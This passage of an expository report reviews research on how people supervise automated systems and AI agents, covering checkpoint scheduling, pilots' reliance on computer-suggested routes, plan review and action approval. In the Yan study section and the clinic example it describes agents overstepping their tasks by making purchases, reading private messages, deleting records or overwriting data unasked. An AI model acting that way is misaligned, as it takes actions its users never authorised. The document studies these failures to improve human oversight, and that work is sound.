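If the detection rate falls below 25 per cent, perhaps because the manager has grown used to finding nothing, the check costs more than it saves. The sensible response is to improve the check or make the deletion less final, because the danger is greatest in that case. Applying the rule mechanically would mean deleting the records without looking. The manager could open only appointments on the first twelve days of a month, since swapping the day and month on any later day would produce an impossible date. Or the clinic could keep an encrypted copy for a month, which would make any errors found in that time much cheaper to repair.

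The rule is reliable only if the estimate of the loss is accurate. A clinic that counts only its own forty hours of phone calls will check too little, because it leaves out what a patient loses by missing treatment. That loss is hard to express in minutes of staff time.

### Horvitz's rule for a single decision

The rule for irreversible steps is close to a more general one that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

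To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz assigns a utility, a number expressing how good an outcome is, to each of four cases. The program acts or does not act, and the user either wants the action or does not. The expected utility of acting is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by the probability that the user wants the action, and the same goes for doing nothing. Setting the two averages equal gives the probability above which acting is better:

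p* = h / (h + b)

Here *h* is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when the user does not want the action, and *b* is how much better acting is when the user does want it. If an unwanted appointment window does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should open one only when the probability that the user wants it is at least 75 per cent. The threshold rises when the user is deep in other work, because interrupting them does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help them does more harm.

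Asking is a third option, which usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is less convenient than having the program do the right thing straight away. With this option there are typically two thresholds. The program does nothing when the probability that the action is wanted is below the lower one, asks when it is between the two, and acts when it is above the higher one. In the deletion example, where a check takes 30 minutes and the possible loss is 2,400 minutes, the agent should ask unless it is more than 98.75 per cent sure that the records are correct, assuming that the manager always gives the right answer.

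Horvitz also recommends doing less when uncertain. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing. Similarly, an advisor could give the clinic firm instructions for the export but only an outline of the cleaning. But Horvitz's calculation covers one decision at a time. In a long task, the value of checking now depends on when the next check will come and how much work would be lost by then.

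### A schedule for a whole task

Zhou and colleagues extend the calculation to a whole task carried out by an AI agent. They first watched eight people supervise three commercial or open-source agents on five tasks, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. When something went wrong, most people confirmed that there was an error, went through the steps in order to find the first mistake, and corrected it. The agent then redid the work from that step on.

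This differs from the simple formula because the agent keeps the correct steps at the start of a failed block. The success rate and the times can also vary from step to step.

Suppose that a person has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Zhou and colleagues write T[i, j] for the expected time to finish from there, leaving out the agent's first run, which takes the same time under any schedule. With shorter symbols than theirs, the equation is:

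T[i, j] = C(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(i+1…m) + R(m) + E(m…j) + V(m−1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from i+1 to j that could contain the first mistake.

- C(j) is the time to confirm the result after step j.
- P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps since the last check are right. V(j) is the expected time to finish from step j if the person chooses the best possible next check, in other words the smallest value of T[j, k] for any later step k.
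- F(m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one.
- D is the time to inspect the steps up to and including m, R the time to explain the correction, and E the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.
- V(m−1) is the expected time to finish from the last correct step, since the repeated steps may go wrong again.

To find the best schedule, a computer starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. For each possible starting point, it compares every position for the next check and stores the best. This method, called *dynamic programming*, avoids evaluating every complete schedule separately. Zhou and colleagues leave the correction time R out of this search because someone has to correct every mistake no matter when it is found.

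Their example has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Working backwards gives an expected 3.22 units to finish from a verified step 2, and 5.48 from a verified step 1. If the person first checks after step 2, the expected total has four parts:

- The check itself takes 1 unit.
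- Both steps are right with probability 0.49, which leaves 3.22 units of work and contributes 1.58.
- Step 1 is wrong with probability 0.3. The person inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the task resumes from the start, which contributes 3.15.
- Step 2 is the first wrong step with probability 0.21. The person inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and the task resumes from step 1, which contributes 1.78.

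The total is 7.51 units. Putting the first check after step 1 would give 7.69, after step 3 it would give 7.85, and at the end 8.89. The best schedule therefore has checks after steps 2 and 5, one after the two unreliable steps and one at the end. (The paper's description of the example can be read as adding a check after step 3, apparently because its diagram numbers each starting point by the step about to run.)

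In simulations, the schedule also concentrated checks around unreliable steps. For a 16-step image-editing task, it placed a check after nearly every step when p was 0.70 or lower, but only one at the end when p was 0.99. Reliability on some tasks has already reached that level. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 linked mathematics problems, and it answered 65 of 70 chains correctly in one go, or about 99.5 per cent per problem. For short tasks of that kind, saving time is no longer a strong reason to check partway through.

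### The test with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight participants, recruited from a university community, each supervised simulated agents on three tasks: shopping (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing the cooking game *Overcooked* (16 steps). The researchers set how long the agent took and planted errors modelled on mistakes that real agents had made. Participants did each task under both arrangements, with different content but the error in the same place.

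Average completion time fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54 per cent. It fell by 17 per cent for shopping, 16 per cent for *Overcooked* and 7 per cent for image editing. Intermediate checks took more time in total, but each was 38 per cent quicker, and participants spent less time diagnosing errors and redoing work. The schedule cut completion time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and by 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred checking at the end.

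This is good evidence that one or more well-timed checks can save time when an agent has made an early mistake, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because all six trials in the comparison contained an error. The seventh trial, which had no errors, was not in the comparison. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed for the three tasks (87.5, 91 and 93 per cent per step), about a third of real runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow them down. However, a constant success rate makes an early first error more likely than a late one, so spreading the errors across the task may have understated the benefit of checking.

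The experiment also did not compare the schedule with a simpler one, such as a single check halfway through. The researchers compared it with simpler schedules only in simulation, using checks at random points. Random schedules with the right average number of checks came close to the calculated one. When every step is about equally reliable, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions.

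### Where the assumptions fail

Zhou and colleagues assume that results are clearly right or wrong, but some of their participants could not say whether an agent had made a mistake when it booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. Similarly, two clinic records with the same name and address may be duplicates, or they may belong to a father and son. In such cases the person checking has to choose between alternatives, which may take longer and may be worth doing before the agent does the work.

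The calculation also assumes that an error makes everything after it wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that agents rarely recovered after a first error, but it mostly tested small or older models on artificial tasks. An agent that tests and repairs its own work has a higher effective success rate and needs fewer checks. But it may repair only the errors its tests can detect, leaving people to look for the ones that are hardest to see.

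The assumption of perfect detection is more serious. In 5 of the 40 trials in the first study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an existing error, even though their only job was to supervise. For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues report completion times and preferences, but not how many errors participants missed. Experiments in which people approve agents' actions have measured missed errors directly.

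Missed errors can make checking look more efficient. Suppose someone checks every five steps at p = 0.95 but notices only 60 per cent of the faulty blocks, and errors that pass a check are never found later. By Zhao and colleagues' formula for imperfect checks, a 20-step task ends with an error about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent with no checks. Because fewer blocks are redone, the average time per step is 1.62 minutes, compared with 1.81 for a reviewer who catches every faulty block, so an organisation that measures only speed would reward the less attentive reviewer.

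It would be better to report the time a check takes together with the share of errors it detects. *Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2015) does this for each type of check on computer hardware, using the term "recall" for the detection rate. Repeating a check can also help. In the example, a second, independent check that also catches 60 per cent of errors would cut the share of tasks ending with an error from 36 to about 17 per cent. But if two people read the same misleading summary, their checks are not independent, and the second may catch little that the first missed.

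Finally, the schedule minimises only time. If the clinic's agent is reliable enough, the schedule may include only one check, at the end, after the agent has deleted the old records. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be. The clinic could use the calculated schedule for exporting, cleaning and importing, and decide separately whether to check before the deletion, based on what it and its patients could lose.

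## Experiments with airline pilots

The formulas for spacing checks take the detection rate as given. But in two experiments with professional pilots, what people noticed depended heavily on how they arrived at the proposal they were judging. In the first, pilots looked for a route around bad weather, either building it themselves or starting from a complete route found by a computer. In the second, they had to approve single actions before the aircraft's automation carried them out.

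### Three ways to find a route around a storm

An airliner takes off with a complete flight plan, but crews often have to change it in the air because of storms, congestion or a sick passenger. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared three versions of a program that helps with these changes. Every version displayed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and worked out the altitudes, arrival time and remaining fuel for any route the pilot entered. They differed in who proposed the route:

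- In the *sketching* version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- In the *constraints* version, the pilot could also set the most turbulence and rain they would accept, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- In the *automatic* version, the computer displayed a complete route at the start, with both limits set to none. The pilot could accept it, keep the original route, sketch another, or change the limits and ask again.

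This is the advisory setting because nobody flew the routes. Pilots who built a route one leg at a time had no outcomes from earlier legs to learn from. Like the planners who used MAPGEN, they assembled a plan in pieces before anyone carried it out.

Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines volunteered, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version. After training, which took about half of a three-hour session, each pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), a progress report on the project, explains that pilots thought aloud as they worked. Afterwards they judged the full range of possible routes for each case, including routes they had not considered at the time.

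| Case | Number of pilots, out of ten, who | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | worked out routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | went north, the more efficient way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | worked out routes in more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
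| 4 | went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | worked out routes in more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### When the computer's route was good

In the first case, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area. All thirty pilots went north of it. Most of those who could get a route from the computer took that route, but six of the ten who had to sketch their own stayed further from the storm.

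Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one decision. To sketch a northern route, pilots had to choose at one navigation point between staying north and starting to turn south towards the destination. They had to zoom in on the map to choose, and there they could see that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm. Several then wondered what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Eighteen of the twenty pilots in the other two groups looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and concluded that it looked fine. One checked that it was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, then selected it without mentioning that the forecast might be wrong.

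The researchers had made a similar oversight. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not realise this applied to the first case until they saw the results.

This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from what pilots said and which displays they opened, and the experiment did not isolate it. The sketchers did not necessarily choose better, since every route was reasonable and two sketchers wasted some fuel by leaving the original route too late. The case establishes that a finished route changed how pilots examined the problem. Whether they had asked for the route seems to have made little difference, since the constraints and automatic groups behaved almost identically.

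Something similar could happen in the clinic. A receptionist who reads a finished plan may check that the steps are in a sensible order. If she has to decide for herself how to clean the dates, she will probably open the exported file and may notice that some dates put the day first and others the month.

In the second case, the computer's suggestion helped. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the storm looked smaller to the south, but the winds were much better to the north. Four sketchers went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers never opened the wind map. Only three of the ten pilots in the constraints group opened it, but nine went north because the computer suggested that route. A good suggestion can therefore protect people who have not checked everything they should.

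### When the computer's route was poor

For the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather that would lead the program to make a bad suggestion. The program treated forecasts as certain. When the limits allowed no turbulence and no rain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown and merged. When the limits allowed a little of each, it proposed a more sensible route to the west.

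The quality of the complete plan therefore depended on a setting that pilots using the automatic version had not chosen. They could change it, but the suggested route did not show how much difference that would make. An AI advisor could avoid this problem by also stating what it would recommend if the user slightly relaxed one requirement.

Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the constraints group and one in the sketching group. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. That claim rests on a comparison of four pilots with one. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about a 30 per cent chance of a difference at least that large even if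 the two versions had the same effect. For the difference between nine and two in the first case, the chance is below 1 per cent. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a complete route influences pilots' choices than that it leads them to choose badly.

The order of the cases may also have mattered. The automatic group had already seen two good suggestions before the poor one, which could have made them more trusting. Everyone did the cases in the same order, so the results cannot separate the effect of this trust from the effect of the poor suggestion itself.

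The four pilots who accepted the computer's route did not do so immediately. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several found the western route but rejected it only because the forecast included moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They saw no other alternative, so they went back to the route the computer had suggested first. They showed no sign of considering whether the storms on either side of it might grow.

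For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for why the pilots accepted bad advice. The pilots had made an effort, but they applied a strict test to the alternative while the first suggestion remained the default. A designer who thinks they were lazy or too trusting might just tell them to be more careful.

According to Smith and McCoy, the four pilots concluded in the debriefing that their choice had been very poor. They evidently knew enough to reject the route but did not use that knowledge when they chose it, although being asked to judge the routes again may itself have hinted that something was wrong. In the progress report, none of the nine pilots in the constraints group made the same mistake, whereas the final count is three of ten. One additional pilot cannot explain that increase. The researchers may have reclassified some routes, or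 may at first have counted only pilots who thought their own choice was poor.

Sketching did not prevent bad plans either. One pilot chose the eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. At each point he considered only the next leg, and he chose the one that kept him further from the nearest storm. He never compared going east with going west, and in the debriefing he said the western route was clearly better. Another pilot who sketched went all the way around the eastern side of the weather, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route would have needed.

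Step-by-step guidance carries the same risk, because a person who judges each step separately may never ask whether a different plan would be better overall. The receptionist could follow every export and cleaning instruction correctly without considering whether the clinic should keep its old program for past appointments and use the new one only for new appointments.

### A case with no right answer

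In the fourth case, there was a single storm near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Going north saved three minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting slowly in that direction. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. The automatic group chose the suggested northern route somewhat more often than the others, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

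Pilots disagreed about how much a margin of safety was worth. Some preferred to save time and fuel by going north, while others accepted the longer southern route to be surer of avoiding the storm. Neither choice was an error, so this case has no detection rate. But an advisor that presents one complete plan has already made the trade-off, and the person may not realise there was one. Layton and colleagues conclude that people need to be able to work out their own alternatives even when the computer offers suggestions.

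### What the researchers recommended

Their main proposal is for the computer to find the best route in each general direction, such as north and south of a storm, and display the routes together. The computer would still search for the routes, but the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. In the clinic, the AI system could present one plan that deletes the old records immediately and another that keeps an encrypted copy for a month, with the costs and risks of each.

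They also suggest that the program could hide or dim stretches of airway with too much turbulence while the pilot builds a route. It could warn about routes that pass close to a developing storm, or leave them out of its suggestions. A second person could also help, for example if the crew reviewed a route proposed by ground staff. The researchers tested none of these ideas. They warn that pilots might fixate on the routes on the screen and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

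Smith and McCoy do not accept the common advice to keep the person "in the loop" as a sufficient rule. They give a reason to involve the user, which is that designers may overlook a situation, misjudge how their program will respond to it, simplify the problem to save time, or make a mistake. But users make mistakes too, and can consider only so many alternatives in the time they have. The right division of work therefore depends on which of these errors is more likely in a given task and how much harm it would do. This agrees with the results, since the computer helped in the second case and did harm in the third.

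### Dispatchers and everyday use

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith et al. (1997) discuss the pilots and dispatchers together in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They report that a suggestion appearing early in someone's own assessment can affect how they understand the situation and compare solutions. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

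The results from dispatchers extend the finding to a second profession, but the dispatchers used the same program on the same weather cases as the pilots. The joint analysis also includes the original thirty pilots, so it is not an independent replication.

Both groups worked at a desktop computer with no passengers or fuel at stake. Real crews can discuss a route with each other, a dispatcher and air traffic control, which gives them more chances to catch a mistake. Some pilots using the old displays planned the first part of a flight from the forecast map, apparently without realising that it did not show the current weather. A clearer display might have prevented some of the errors, and a modern program could take account of uncertainty in the forecast. Four in ten is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many people would accept a bad plan from an AI system today. How a finished plan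 affects what people examine depends less on the technology, but confirming this would require a test in another field.

Dispatchers do turn down suggestions in their daily work. The magazine Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32 per cent of the suggestions from a program called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. Flyways alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route, so they can compare its suggestions with their own work. That may make them more critical, but the acceptance rate does not show how many accepted suggestions were poor or how many rejected ones were good.

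### Asking pilots to consent to each action

A pilot can also leave the detailed work to the automation and approve its actions. Under what aviation researchers call *management by consent*, the automation may not act until the pilot has explicitly agreed. This is the equivalent of action approval in the agentic setting. Under *management by exception*, the automation can start an action on its own, and the pilot has to intervene if something is wrong.

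Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots use their power to refuse or intervene. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, the instructions that air traffic controllers give. Every descent contained a different conflict. Either the clearance included incompatible goals, or the automation was going to implement the clearance inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict.

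The pilots missed more conflicts under time pressure. They were particularly poor at detecting faults in how the automation would implement a clearance, and most likely to miss those faults when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system, combined with the difficulty of predicting what it would do next.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), Olson explains why extra actions are so hard to catch. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits for a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. After confirming the new runway, the pilot has no reason to check whether the limits are still there. Making the information available may not be enough. In one simulator study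 Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

The clinic's manager could make a similar mistake. Suppose she approves an import of appointments, and the agent also overwrites some patients' billing addresses. If she opens a few appointments and they are correct, she will think the import went well. A request for approval should therefore list everything the agent will change, with anything she did not ask for at the top.

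Pilots nevertheless strongly preferred management by consent when Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 of them for *Automation management strategies*, and they most often cited control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of the surveyed pilots at some point.

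The survey and the experiment are compatible. Requiring consent lets a pilot stop an action, but only if they notice a problem with it. Time pressure makes pilots less eager to be asked and less able to give a useful answer. This is a reason to ask for approval earlier, while the pilot has time to examine the action, and to ask less often about trivial actions.

This result is not a reason to abolish approvals, because all eight descents used management by consent. The experiment therefore did not test whether pilots would have caught more or fewer conflicts if the automation had acted first. Pilots could also be worse at detecting conflicts in ordinary flying than in the experiment. Every descent contained a conflict, and pilots who had found one may have started looking for the next, while a crew on a routine flight has little reason to expect any.

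## Experiments on approving an AI agent's plan or its actions

The pilots who had to consent to each action valued that power but missed many of the conflicts it was supposed to let them stop. Experiments with AI agents have found similar gaps. People can prefer an arrangement and feel more in control under it without catching more errors.

### Editing the plan and supervising the work

He and colleagues analysed results from 248 online participants who worked with an agent on six everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones, and acted only in a simulation. One group could edit the agent's plan before work began. A second group supervised the work as the agent proposed one action at a time, and could accept each action, comment on it or specify a different one. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

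The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Supervising only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
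| Change an alarm | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book flights | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The currency task required two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so the agent always left one out. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step. This was the only task where editing significantly improved the plan, but almost nine in ten of the participants who could edit still ended with a wrong result. Those who only supervised could not fix the problem because they could not add a step once the agent had started. A checkpoint is much less useful if the person can reject the next action but not change the rest of the plan.

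Editing also made correct plans worse. The alarm plan started with the top rating of 5, but its average rating fell to 4.3 among people who only edited. Their success rate was 20 percentage points lower than among people who did nothing. The correct plans for the flights and the trip to Japan also got slightly worse on average.

Supervision made the most difference on the Japan trip task, where it raised the success rate from about 5 to 23 per cent. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, a mistake nobody could have found by reading the plan. Across all the tasks, about a third of the top-rated plans led to a wrong result, so approving even a very good plan was weak protection with this agent.

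### Trust in flawed plans

For each of the three flawed plans, He and colleagues found that only 3 to 21 per cent of people who could not edit the plan distrusted it. Among those who could edit it, 7 to 27 per cent had trust that matched the quality of their final plan, which was not a significant improvement.

These figures overstate how gullible participants were. The researchers classed the credit card plan as flawed, but it gave a correct result in 78 per cent of attempts without human help, so trusting it to work was fairly reasonable. The currency plan is a better test because it always failed unless someone changed it. Of the people who could not edit it, 11 per cent distrusted it in one group and 20 per cent in the other. If the clinic's manager noticed swapped dates that rarely, her 30-minute check before the deletion would take more time than it saved.

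The flaw in the currency plan was unusual, though. The plan mentioned both transactions, and users could spot the problem only by remembering a rule about the software from a short tutorial. Someone who understood the request perfectly could still miss it. The swapped dates in the clinic are similar, because "put all dates into one format" is a sensible instruction and the agent makes the mistake when carrying it out.

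People who edited plans were less confident in the planning, and people who supervised the execution were less confident in the execution. Both forms of involvement also increased some kinds of mental effort. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. One participant admitted leaving most plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

### One step at a time or the whole task in phases

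A year earlier, an experiment on data analysis had already found that people can feel more in control without clearly catching more errors. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three tools that used a language model to write and run code:

- The *conversational* tool worked like an ordinary chatbot. It attempted the whole task, and the user could then ask for changes.
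- The *phasewise* tool divided the whole task into assumptions about the data, a plan and the code. The user could edit all three.
- The *stepwise* tool displayed the assumptions and code for one step at a time, and the user could edit them before it went on.

The phasewise tool thus offered a complete plan that people could change, while the stepwise tool left later steps open. Eighteen people used all three tools. Each task contained two problems that the AI would get wrong without help. For example, a request for the five best-rated Nivea products failed unless the user noticed that the data listed several Nivea sub-brands and that the ratings needed cleaning.

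Participants felt significantly more in control with the phasewise and stepwise tools, and found it easier to check the results and to intervene. But in 31 of 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when an error remained, and a researcher had to point it out. This happened 13 times with the conversational tool, 10 with the phasewise tool and 8 with the stepwise tool. This order is consistent with smaller steps helping people find errors, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Completion times did not differ significantly between the tools.

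Participants liked the stepwise tool because each piece was small enough to understand. Several disliked not knowing what would come next, and one did not want everything done at once but still wanted to "know what it's gonna do next". An outline of the whole task that left the details of later steps open would meet both wishes, and it would resemble Bratman's idea of a partial plan.

People hesitated to correct early steps in the new tools because the software then regenerated everything after them and discarded any later edits. A receptionist who has spent an hour fixing the imported appointments may be reluctant to change the cleaning rule, even if she suspects it is wrong. One participant also felt less need to validate the work after inspecting each step. With less validation, someone could miss an error that appears only in the result as a whole.

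### How developers review plans

Rubber-stamping is hard to study in a short experiment because people know someone is watching. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, first asked 10 software practitioners how they review the plans that coding agents write. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One developer said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

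Developers often skimmed a plan because they could reverse the change or intended to check the finished code, and some of this skimming was a sensible use of time. One developer spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another read at most one page of a plan before accepting it, and later found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes.

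The interviews show that rubber-stamping happens, but a sample of 10 people from the researchers' own networks is too limited to show how common it is. Approval rates do not show this either. Felder and colleagues report that engineers using a coding system called HULA approved 82 per cent of its plans in real use. They also cite research in which people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes came to approve more of them and comment less. Both findings could be the result of good work by the agents.

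Even a careful reader can think a plan is complete when neither the reader nor the agent knows what is missing. One developer described a plan that relied on a connection the network did not allow, a restriction recorded only deep in another team's internal documentation. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

### A more structured plan

Felder and colleagues built a planning tool, Waypoint, to deal with these problems. The agent writes a plan that lists its assumptions and the evidence for each, explains unusual decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and sets out the tests that the finished work must pass. Technical details stay hidden until someone opens them. Developers can comment on any part of the plan. An assumption counts as accepted unless the developer objects, because requiring a click for each one could have encouraged more rubber-stamping.

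Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. They planned one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Most developers preferred Waypoint. Fifteen found it easier to give feedback on the plan with Waypoint, and 14 felt more confident using it for large or risky changes. On average, developers rated their sense of control at 4.13 out of 5 with Waypoint, compared with 3.25 with the ordinary plan modes. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes.

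Participants spent an average of 18.0 minutes on review and revision with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary plan modes, including the time the agent took to revise the plan. More of their comments with Waypoint were about substance. They made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with 7. They made fewer requests about how the plan was presented. In 7 of the 32 sessions across both arrangements, participants asked no questions and requested no changes.

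Fifteen of the 16 developers said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but they did not score significantly higher on a quiz. The quiz had only three questions, two about the existing code, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Developers became more willing to authorise the agent's work, but there is no clear evidence that they understood it better.

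The experiment did not measure how many errors developers caught, because the researchers planted none in the plans. Agents later carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the tests for the requested features, as did 16 attempts without a plan. The tests were evidently too easy to reveal a difference, since one of the passing results lacked the planned changes to the web and mobile versions. Agents did follow more of the requests that developers had added with Waypoint (31 of 33, compared with 11 of 18), but that measures the agents' work after approval. Planting a few false assumptions in each plan could test whether the extra ten minutes of review are worth it.

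### Approving actions during the work

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested what people allow an agent to do once it is working. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions during a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were what Yan calls *overreach*, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

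One group had to approve every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, a language model that had let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
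|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. The rules blocked significantly less overreach than approving every action did. The difference between the rules and the automated review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in every group reported feeling a high level of control, with no significant differences between groups, so their sense of control did not reflect the weaker protection under the rules.

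### Why the rules blocked least

Participants seldom used the rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and those rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to them for a decision. The "never" rules blocked 31, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants approved 133 of the 199 actions sent back to them, so about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead did so because a person had just approved them.

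It is less clear why this group approved so many requests. Part of the reason may be that people who strongly objected to an action had already chosen "never" and were not asked about it, so those who were asked were more willing. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because 19 of the 35 people who set rules approved the lounge pass when asked. Even if everyone else in that group is counted as refusing, that is 54 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of the people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps setting rules made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment cannot test this.

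Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision. In this simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones. Participants could not have known this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". A "never" rule for spending money would also have blocked the airport ride they needed. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known person but asking about new recipients. In the clinic, the manager could let the agent delete exact duplicates but never a record that exists in only one place.

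Overreach is sometimes welcome. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of it, so the blocking rates reflect both what people noticed and what they wanted. More worryingly, participants approved 24 of 56 requests for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but this at least shows that people can answer a request made during the work differently from the same question asked beforehand.

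The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Blocking every action it referred would have prevented all the overreach, but also three necessary actions. The requests described each action in the same words that the other groups saw. A request that also explained why the reviewer had referred the action might have worked better, though nobody tested this.

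Participants had no real money or data at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also added people to the rules group after the random assignment, but found a similar result without them. The rules would also be harder to apply in real use, because software has to decide which category an action belongs to. In a separate test, a language model sorted tools into categories from their descriptions. A "never" rule based on its choices would have missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked.

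### Progress reports in a car

People can also follow an agent's work without approving anything. In *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), 45 people sat in a mock car and gave a voice assistant tasks with several steps, such as finding a contact's address in an email and planning a route with a charging stop if the battery would run low. For some tasks, the assistant acknowledged the request and then stayed silent until it had finished. For others, it reported its planned steps and its results along the way. The researchers scripted all its responses so every participant heard the same thing.

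The progress reports made the assistant seem much faster. They also improved the experience, increased trust and slightly reduced the effort people reported. These effects held whether participants were only talking to the assistant or also keeping a simulated car in its lane.

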